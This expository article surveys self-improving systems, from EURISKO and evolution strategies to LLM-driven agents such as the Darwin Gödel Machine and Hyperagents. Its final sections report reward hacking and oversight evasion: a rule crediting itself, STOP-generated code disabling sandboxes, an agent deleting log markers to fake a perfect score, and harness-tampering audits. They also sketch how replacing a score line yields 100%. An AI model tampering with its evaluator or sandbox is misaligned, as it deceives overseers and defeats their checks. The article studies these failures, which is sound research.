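Here *M* is the old mutation-prompt, *M*′ is the new one, and *H* is a further instruction, such as "Improve the following instruction." The plus sign means the system joins the two texts before giving them to the model. The solution, the edit and the rule for making edits are therefore all ordinary sentences.

EURISKO's heuristics also edited other heuristics, but they needed slots to do it safely. Sentences don't need slots, because a model can follow almost any grammatical rewording. It is harder to tell which mutation-prompts are good, because Promptbreeder keeps each one with a set of task-prompts. A poor mutation-prompt can survive if other edits made its task-prompts good. Friedberg's machine similarly credited instructions with successes they hadn't caused.

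### Is it enough to ask the model many times?

If a language model already tends to propose sensible programs, the evolutionary search around it may add little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One simple method sampled many solutions from the model and kept the best. Another prompted the model with a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on a budget of $20 per problem.

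Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six. The method that reused programs also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. But on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, both simple methods reached only 438, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is uncertain because the researchers could afford only one run of it per problem.

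How people described the problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, the two simple methods and ShinkaEvolve all lowered a known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

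*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests an approach between repeated sampling and a full archive. In each round, a language model proposes up to 512 edits to the current best program. The method tests them all and replaces the current program if an edited version scores at least as well. It stores nothing else between rounds. On circle packing, it beat repeated sampling and set a record among published methods after 14 rounds, or about 7,200 edits. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it did no better than repeated sampling.

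The circle-packing record is a weak test of which method is best. It exceeded the previous best by less than one hundred-millionth and AlphaEvolve's result by about 0.005%, so several methods have probably come close to the limit. A more useful finding is that, when the aim was to find one excellent program, randomly changing the language model's weights worked worse than ordinary sampling from the unchanged model, which varies only the text.

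These results seem to contradict the tests of FunSearch and *CodeEvolve*, in which evolution and archives helped. This is partly because the researchers measured different things. Beck and colleagues wanted a simple method that worked within hours, and did not try to minimise the number of edits, whereas *CodeEvolve* counted evaluations. An archive could therefore still be worth having when each test takes five hours. Language models also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, which may be why repeated sampling failed in FunSearch but did well against ShinkaEvolve.

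### Does this solve Lenat's problem?

Lenat found that small edits to heuristics rarely made sense, and he tried to solve this by changing how he wrote them. One view is that language models supply the connection he lacked between a rule's text and its meaning. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that older systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights, and that natural language makes the search for workable changes much smaller.

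The bug-fixing test and FunSearch's comparison with random edits support this view. In EURISKO, a slot indicated what a piece of code was for, but a language model can often infer that from names and the surrounding code. For example, if a rule prescribed lime for a sulphuric acid spill without giving a reason, a model with enough knowledge of chemistry could work out why lye was a poor substitute.

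The opposing view is that a language model mostly proposes familiar changes. *Evolution through Large Models* described its operator as approximating changes that people would be likely to make. In an experiment on speeding up existing software, republished by HackerNoon, a search that included a language model's edits found many improvements, but the best one came from standard random edits. Familiar edits can still lead to unfamiliar results when a system makes millions of them and builds on the best. FunSearch found a previously unknown cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, although it needed a skeleton that people had designed. On the molecule task, the model's knowledge alone was soon not enough.

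A stronger objection is that these systems depend on an evaluator. Ren and colleagues point out that EURISKO relied on its user to judge results and remove bad rules, and that modern systems still need reliable evaluation. Most of the successes above came from problems where a computer can verify the answer exactly, such as by counting points or testing whether circles overlap. Even then, Beck and colleagues had to add checks because some programs scored well by exploiting gaps in the evaluator.

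Noise in the test scores causes a different kind of error. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for ways to combine several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches selected combinations that had been lucky in the first few tests, and all of these combinations did worse than a simple majority vote on new problems. More proposals make this worse, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be a fluke.

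A language model's edits improved FunSearch's bin-packing heuristic in every run. But a computer can score that heuristic by counting bins, while AM's heuristics had to find interesting mathematics, for which Lenat had no comparable score. The same difficulty arises when an agent edits the instructions that guide its own edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while designing optimisation programs. The system scores the resulting programs, but not the new instructions themselves.

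## How can a system rewrite its own improver without breaking it?

A system that rewrites its own improver needs a rule for deciding which edits to accept, because a bad edit can destroy its ability to repair the improver. Researchers have tried rules ranging from simple inheritance to mathematical proof.

### A step size that evolves with the solution

The smallest part of an improver that a search can usefully change is a single number. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin. Their candidate solutions were lists of numbers, and a mutation added a small random amount to each number. The typical size of that amount, called the step size, is a property of the mutation operator. As Fisher's model shows, no fixed step size suits a whole search.

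Schwefel's solution was to store a step size σ with each candidate and mutate it too:

σ′ = σ × exp(τ*N*₀)

*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + σ′*N*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th number in the candidate, each *N* is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and τ is a small constant, often about 1/√*n* for a list of *n* numbers. With 100 numbers, τ is 0.1, so about two-thirds of new step sizes are within roughly 10% of the old one.

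The program first changes the step size, σ, and then uses the new value to change the candidate. The candidate's score is therefore also evidence about the step size, so the program doesn't have to score step sizes directly. If σ is ten times too large, the new candidate will almost certainly be worse, and the program discards it along with its step size.

The selection rule still needs care. With 100 traits at distance 1 from the optimum, Fisher's formula gives an edit of size 0.01 a 48% chance of helping, compared with 27% for an edit of size 0.12, but the larger edit gains about five times as much per attempt on average. A rule that rewarded any improvement, however small, would favour tiny steps and slow the search. Evolution strategies usually make many candidates in each generation and keep only the best few, so larger gains are more likely to be selected. Many also discard all the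 parents, which stops a lucky candidate with a poor step size from surviving indefinitely.

This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, and it works under unusually easy conditions. Every mutation of σ gives another valid step size, and its effect on the score appears within a generation or so. The selection rule, the value of τ and the shape of the random distribution all stay fixed.

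### Programs that build their own offspring

Lee Spector, who designed the Push programming language, let evolution change how programs reproduce. In 2002, he and Alan Robinson described autoconstructive evolution, in which each Push program contains code for solving a problem and code for building its own children. The system has no separate mutation operator. A program can build a child that reproduces differently, and the child passes that method on.

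A method of reproduction survives if it produces children that can also reproduce, which is hard for random code. A program that reproduces badly can die out even if it solves the problem well. Suppose each program makes two attempts at a child, and each attempt has a 40% chance of producing a program that can itself reproduce. The average program has 0.8 such children, so every lineage eventually dies out. If the chance rises to 60%, the average is 1.2, but 44% of lineages still die out, most of them within three generations.

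The opposite failure is a program that copies itself perfectly, so its lineage is safe but never improves. Spector's systems therefore prohibited exact copies, and later versions also checked that a program's children varied. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), Spector, Nicholas McPhee and others acknowledged that earlier systems of this kind had not solved hard problems. Their new version solved a standard programming problem, but they said they had only anecdotal evidence that the methods of variation had evolved.

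### Keep a change while rewards keep rising

Evolution can continue after losing a lineage because it runs many at once. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considered a learner that has a single uninterrupted life and can't copy itself or repeat a trial. His success-story algorithm lets such a learner change how it learns, but saves what each change replaced so that the algorithm can undo the change.

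Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₖ be the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. At each checkpoint, the algorithm requires

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁))/(*t* − *v*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*ₖ))/(*t* − *v*ₖ)

Each fraction after the first is the average reward per unit of time since one of the changes. The averages must rise from each change to the next. If they don't, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again, until the condition holds or no changes are left.

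Suppose a learner changes itself at hour 100, when its total reward is 100, and again at hour 200, when its total is 300. The table shows two possible results at hour 300.

| Average reward per hour | Total reward of 600 | Total reward of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Since the first change | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Since the second change | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Decision | Keep both changes | Undo the second change |

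In the second case, the first change survives because 1.75 is still more than 1.5. It has to pass again at every later checkpoint, so a change that first passed by luck may not last.

The rule scores a change by everything that happens afterwards, including any later changes it made possible, so it can favor a change that makes the learner better at learning. But it can't separate cause from coincidence, so if the task gets easier over time, useless changes pass too. A change that takes a thousand hours to help may fail at the first checkpoint. The learner must also be unable to alter the saved copies and the checking code.

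### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber later proposed a much stricter rule in *Goedel Machines* (2003). His machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine's original software includes axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. As *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, explains, a proof searcher systematically generates pairs, each a proof and a program. When a proof shows that running the paired program would increase utility, the machine runs that program, which may rewrite any part of the software. The program may even destroy the proof searcher if the machine can prove that this is worthwhile.

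The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing the search, which might find something better later. An accepted rewrite is therefore the best choice according to the machine's axioms, not just an improvement on the old code. If the axioms are wrong about the world, a rewrite can be harmful even when its proof is valid. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to reject some good rewrites.

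The more immediate obstacle is the amount of computation needed to search for a proof. If each step of a proof offers ten choices and the shortest useful proof has 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ candidates of that length. *Goedel Machines* describes an initial proof searcher with an optimal order of complexity, but that optimality ignores constant factors, which can be enormous. The machine has a single lifetime, so searching for proofs leaves it less time to earn rewards.

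For a system built around a language model, it isn't even clear what the axioms would be. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but can help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, depending on how the model was trained and on the task. Nobody can deduce which will happen from a description of the model's billions of weights.

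Yu and colleagues wrote that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. This overstates the achievement, because the systems that followed test each change instead of proving that it helps, and the proof was the defining part of a Gödel machine.

### Tests in place of proofs

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applies this idea to a short program. An improver in STOP takes a scoring function, a solution to be improved and a language model, and returns a new solution. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also be the solution:

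*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other tasks. Each improver writes the next one. STOP assumes that a program that improves ordinary solutions well will also improve improvers well. The model proposed non-trivial improvements less often when it was given an English description of the scoring function instead of its source code.

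Later systems edit a whole agent, which is a language model plus its agent code (the program of prompts, tools and control logic around it). In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the agent could edit all of its tools, its sub-agents and even the mechanisms that oversaw them. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), this system, SICA, tests its agents on benchmarks and makes the best one the editor for the next round.

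This strict form of selection leaves the system dependent on one agent at a time. When other researchers ran SICA for comparison, it hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and could no longer modify itself. They did not report whether one of its own edits caused the errors.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of a single editor. It starts with one simple coding agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run shell commands, view or overwrite whole files, and rewrite its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. It can't change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the procedure that chooses which agent to edit next.

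In each cycle, the system chooses a parent agent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then creates a new agent by writing that improvement into its own code. The old version stays in the archive. The records given to o1 included the benchmark's hidden tests, which could have let an agent hard-code answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

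The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. No agent's probability falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

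Every new agent first attempts 10 tasks. The system discards an agent if its code doesn't run or it can no longer edit a set of files. The others enter the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, and attempt 50 more tasks on the main benchmark. An agent attempts another 140 tasks if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the top two.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported by users of open-source Python software. The agent has to change the software so that it passes hidden tests. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages. Over the course of 80 new agents, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

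Many of the useful edits were ordinary software engineering. One let the agent view selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. Others made it attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and use a model to pick the best solution. In the lineage that led to the best agent on SWE-bench Verified, the score temporarily fell twice. A rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked that route and some of the routes to EQU in Avida.

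Zhang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The last column shows the share of new agents in the SWE-bench runs that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (subset) | Still able to edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
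| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one poor but working edit became the starting point for all later edits, and the Polyglot score didn't improve.

Letting improved agents make the edits also seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker. A score near one-third on the 50-task Polyglot subset has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could partly be luck. Three runs of the complete system averaged 40.7% on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation on that benchmark. Each version created the same number of new agents, but a two-week run of the complete system on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement and about the same for the version without the archive.

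Most of the cost came from testing the agents. Testing one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost about $350, so stopping after ten would cost roughly $60. The less successful versions may have been cheaper partly because more of their agents failed the first check. Better agents also tended to use more computation on each task.

### How often self-edits fail

The last column of the table shows how often self-edits break an improver, which is rarely measured. In the complete system, 48.7% of new agents lost the basic ability to edit code, even though a language model wrote the edits. In the two weaker versions, 67.5% did.

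Checking every new agent stops these failures from compounding. The archive also protects older agents from faulty edits, so the system always has a working improver to return to.

Language models may still be better than random mutation despite these failure rates. In Schulte and colleagues' experiments, about a third of random edits left the program working, but each edit changed only a single statement or instruction. An edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine can add an entire feature, which has many more places to go wrong, and is meant to improve the program rather than just keep it working.

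In the complete system, about 41 of 80 agents kept the ability to edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the original agent made every edit. This difference suggests that some agents became better at editing themselves. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how many edits raised the score by more than chance would explain.

### What the benchmark scores are worth

The quality of the accepted changes depends on the tests used to judge them. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had checked its problems and judged them all solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that cast doubt on this, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.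 That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, rated the set "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Faulty tests can make the system undervalue a good edit, and memorised solutions can inflate a score. Neither easily explains a rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model and were scored on the same tests. Memorisation may still have contributed, since better tools could help a model carry out a fix it had partly memorised. The first 60 tasks also came from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, so the search could have favoured edits that suited those projects.

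Tests on other tasks and models are better evidence that the edits were useful. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the evolved code raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 19.0% to 59.5%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%, so some of its edits may have mostly made up for weaknesses in o3-mini.

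### Ranking an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own coding score was only weakly correlated with the long-term success of its descendants, so a low-scoring agent could have better descendants than a high-scoring one. This finding challenges an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, that an agent with a high coding score will also be good at improving itself. The assumption is reasonable because editing an agent is a coding task.

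Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the fraction of attempted tasks that the clade has solved. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 and 16, so its clade has solved 66 of 180, or 37%. Agent B solves only 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36, so its clade has solved 93 of 180, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score would favour A if both had the same number of working children, whereas the clade estimate favours B.

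The estimate is uncertain when a clade has attempted few tasks, so the system uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, based on the clade's results so far, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Draws for a clade with few results vary widely, so its agent is still sometimes chosen. The draws vary less as the budget runs out, which concentrates the remaining edits on the most promising clades.

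The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. Older systems gave each new agent a full batch of tests, so an agent that failed nine tasks in a row kept using the testing budget. The new system tests one agent on one task at a time, and creates another agent only when *N*^α is at least the number of agents, where *N* is the number of tests so far and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, it needs 100 tests before it can create an eleventh agent.

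On SWE-bench Verified, the new method's best agent scored 56.7%, while two older methods, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, reached 50.0% and 53.3%. A gap of a few points could be due to chance, even on all 500 problems. The 2.38-fold reduction in processor hours is more convincing. An agent that the new method developed with GPT-5 mini also worked with the larger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that agent matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

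Wang and colleagues proved that a system with perfect knowledge of how well each clade would eventually do could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that the system can repeat tests without side effects, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem difficult. The real system can't know how well a clade will eventually do, so it estimates this from the descendants it has already tested. A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is its own score.

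The clade score still fits the purpose better than a single benchmark result, because it measures the consequences of an agent's edits. It resembles Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which judges a change by all the rewards that follow. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a more recent system that uses the clade score to keep edits that don't immediately raise benchmark results.

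### Edits informed by more than one failure

A system can also improve the edits themselves, rather than the choice of parent, by giving the editor more information. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parents from different lineages share their code changes and records of failed tasks. An agent with a broken tool can then copy the solution from another agent whose tool still works. The system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced a similar number of agents. It also needed an average of 1.4 rounds to repair faults in the agents' own code, compared with 5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

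*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor compare several attempts before it changes the code. The attempts may come from one agent working on different tasks, or from two agents of different lineages working on the same task. Suppose a failed task has ten possible causes in the agent's code, only one of them real. An editor that picks a cause at random is right one time in ten. If the same fault caused a second failure, and the two tasks share only three possible causes, an editor that picks from those three is right one time in three. Comparing attempts therefore improves the editor's chance of finding the fault without changing the model or the language of the code, but it can mislead the editor if the two failures have different causes.

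### Making the modification procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt, written for coding tasks, to turn an agent's failures into proposals for changes. An agent that gets better at coding can carry out those proposals more reliably, but it can't change how the system arrives at them. This arrangement also works poorly for subjects other than coding, because learning to write better poetry, for example, doesn't teach an agent to edit its own code.

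*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The initial meta agent gets little guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system keeps the archive and the tests from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The system was tested on three kinds of work. On Polyglot, it made similar progress to the Darwin Gödel Machine, although it was not designed for coding. In paper review, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robotics, agents wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs on tasks not used in the search.

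| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The initial agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, although the language model could already judge papers to some extent. Part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did not differ statistically significantly from the version adapted by hand on either task, so the result mainly shows that the system can replace some human engineering.

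In some runs, the meta agent made useful edits to itself, adding a record of scores over time and a memory for its own conclusions. According to one entry, an attempt to correct overly harsh reviews had gone too far, because the new agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% in two generations. The next edit introduced clearer reasons for rejection. EURISKO had also recorded rules about edits to avoid, but its attempts to edit its own control code all caused bugs.

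Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agent had learned anything general by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and used it to produce 50 new agents. The table shows the median improvement in the share of grades that matched those of human experts.

| Transferred from the earlier subjects | Improvement after 50 new agents |
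|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a system improved its own improver. The meta agent had never worked on mathematics, but almost all of the benefit transferred with it. By contrast, agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier subjects gained nothing when moved to mathematics.

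The size of the gain still needs careful interpretation because the answer format had again made the starting score zero. An editor that had learned to check formats could have gained a great deal from one simple correction. When the system could also edit its meta agent, it reached 0.610 after 200 rounds from the initial agent and 0.640 from a transferred one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver clearly gave the search a faster start, but it may not have raised the score the search could eventually reach.

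Starting with a stronger grader gives a better idea of how much improvement remains once such simple faults are gone. When the system started with an existing human-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average error in the grades fell only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

For stability and safety, Zhang and colleagues did not let the meta agent edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. They also reported preliminary results in which agents changed the rule for choosing parents. They concluded that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

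### The limit set by a frozen model

None of these agents changed the weights of the language model that wrote their edits, so a bad edit could ruin a tool or a prompt but not the model's ability to program. EURISKO lacked this protection because its limited knowledge of programming was stored in the same kind of rules it edited.

A frozen model also limits what the edits can achieve. Agent code can give the model better tools, more attempts and more relevant information, but the model must still identify good ideas and write the code. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within a few points of each other with the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent code. They scored 33.0% and 59.5% respectively with the same evolved code, so the value of an edit depends heavily on the model that uses it.

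There may be a lot of room for improvement below this limit. Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the agent code. The original code evidently made poor use of the model. But at 93.3%, the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left for testing further edits, and a large gain from a poor starting point doesn't mean such gains can continue.

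Developers can get past the limit by switching to a newer model. Weng and colleagues did this partway through their runs, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That improvement came from the company that trained the model, not from the agents' edits. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a future system could rewrite the script that trains its own model, so its edits could change the model's weights. Testing each edit would then require training a model, which generally costs far more than the $350 they spent on 60 tasks.

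## What happens when a system can edit its own evaluator?

The designers of Hyperagents let their system rewrite the code that made its edits, but in the main experiments they kept the tests and the rule for choosing parents out of its reach. A system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score by doing better work or by changing how the work is scored, and the second is often easier. Suppose an agent's program contains this line, which saves the share of tasks it solved:

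```
save(score = solved / attempted)
```

If a system can edit the line that computes its score, replacing `solved / attempted` with `1.0` gives every later version a perfect score. In a fragile language, a random edit to this line would probably crash the program, but a representation that makes useful edits easy also makes this replacement easy, because it is short, runs, and leaves the rest of the program intact. Selection then strongly favours it, because it raises the score to 100%, while a real improvement might raise it from 40% to 42%.

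The problem can get worse as a system improves. Suppose that one edit in 100,000 falsifies the score. Early in a run, when one edit in 1,000 is a real improvement, only about 1% of the edits that raise the score are false. Later, when real improvements are down to one in a million, about 91% are false. Fisher's model explains why improvements become rarer near the optimum, but nothing similar makes the score harder to falsify.

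### Two rules that EURISKO wrote

EURISKO rated the worth of its heuristics on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat couldn't at first see what the rule was doing so well, so he monitored it closely. He found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO's rule H59 got credit for discoveries by listing itself as a discoverer, which it could do without any information about how the scoring worked. Many of the program's rules added entries to slots, and credit was stored in slots that rules could edit like any others. H59 added itself only to conjectures that had already scored well, so its record looked excellent.

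The conjectures were still good, but H59 harmed the search. EURISKO used worth to decide which rules to prefer, so a rule that discovered nothing could run before rules that made discoveries.

During what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

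It was lucky that EURISKO's rule for deleting machine-made rules deleted itself so early. If there had been 100 machine-made rules, deleted in random order, this one would have had only a 5% chance of being among the first five. On average, it would have deleted about half of the others first. With an extra condition exempting itself, it could have deleted all the others, and slots made it easy to add a condition.

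### Lenat's protected core

Lenat found it particularly difficult to prevent tricks like H59's because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. For example, if he had written a rule against claiming credit for other rules' discoveries, an edit could have loosened or deleted it. A second rule to guard the first would have had the same weakness.

He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This avoids an endless series of guards, because the checks no longer depend on code that the rules can edit.

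If a core of this kind contains the formula for worth but rules can still write to the list of discoverers, H59 works as before, because it gives a sound formula a false input. The core would also have to control which rules can add names to the list. Protecting the scores wouldn't stop the second rule either, because that rule deleted heuristics without touching their scores. Saved copies of the heuristics, kept where the system can't change them, would be a better defence against it.

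### Similar shortcuts from language models

Researchers saw similar behaviour in STOP, the short program that uses a language model to improve itself. When they did not strictly enforce limits on its use of computing resources, most of the first programs stayed within the limits. But programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver favoured those.

The researchers also tested how often a model's edits would switch off a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do. They generated 10,000 independent edits with GPT-4 and another 10,000 with GPT-3.5, then searched the text for signs of this, a method that finds only the obvious cases. The signs appeared in 0.42% of GPT-4's edits and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and an explicit warning did not lower either rate. The reasons in the accompanying comments included efficiency. At a rate of 0.42%, a search has an even chance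 of producing at least one such edit within about 165 attempts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no harmful behaviour in the system's main runs. A separate case study used the system to reduce an agent's false claims about having used its tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the checker relied on, without correcting the false claims. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the agent's changes. This is a single case, so it can't show how often such things happen.

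### An audit of self-modifying agents

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in the published records of five systems. "Harness" is another word for agent code. They counted an edit as tampering if it broke a requirement for how a system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its versions. For example, a log must match what happened, and a set of test results must be complete. The definition doesn't depend on intent or on whether the edit raised the score, so it also covers careless bookkeeping.

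The first experiment measured how well language models could find tampering. Another model inserted pairs of edits into real code changes. Both edits in a pair appeared to serve the same purpose, but one broke an obligation and the other was honest. The best auditing model located 86.7% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the honest ones. A simple classifier based on the words in the code did little better than chance, which suggests that an edit's wording rarely reveals whether it is tampering.

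The main audit used a much cheaper model, which located 74.9% of the planted edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the honest ones. The table shows the audit's results. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own agent code.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Average findings per round |
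|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The true rates could be higher or lower than these. The researchers checked only a sample of the auditor's findings by hand, and a false alarm becomes more likely as a change includes more edits. If an honest round contained ten edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag 48% of such rounds. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which were in places where tampering was plausible. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering.

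Wang and colleagues' findings may be consistent with the favourable report on the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs. The machine's designers were looking for harmful or malicious behaviour, while Wang and colleagues counted any broken obligation. About 30% of their findings in that system concerned how it recorded results.

For Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, although the agents could not change the official tests. This may be because they edited evaluation code inside their own programs, such as the code that tracked their progress. Such edits could mislead an agent about which changes had worked, even if the official score stayed correct.

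The audit's results on inheritance are more worrying than the raw rates. The final best agents carried an average of 5.2 audit findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of the edits behind these findings entered in the first ten rounds and were still present after 80 to 100. An archive protects good old versions from bad new edits, but it also preserves a bad edit if the agent carrying it scores well.

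### What a fixed evaluator costs

A system that can't edit its evaluator can still find work that the evaluator scores wrongly. EURISKO's Traveller fleets won through loopholes in rules that the program couldn't change. In STOP, one program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the unedited scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000%. That figure was obviously wrong, but the researchers might not have noticed a similar error that raised the score from 60% to 65%.

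Software tests have the same weakness, because a single edit can pass them while violating what the program's users intended (*SpecBench*, 2026). Someone can also corrupt a fixed evaluator from outside. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a poisoned benchmark led self-modifying agents to write insecure code on unrelated tasks, and the effect persisted as they continued to evolve.

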